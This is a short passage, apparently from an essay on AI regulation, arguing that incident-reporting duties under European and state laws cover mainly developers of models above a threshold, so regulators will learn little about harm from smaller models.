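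The European and state laws also require developers to report serious incidents, and over time these reports could give regulators something like the police records behind the pedestrian curve. But for general-purpose models, the duty falls mainly on developers of models above the threshold. The reports will therefore contain little about harm from models below it, which will make it hard for regulators to judge whether the threshold is in the right place.
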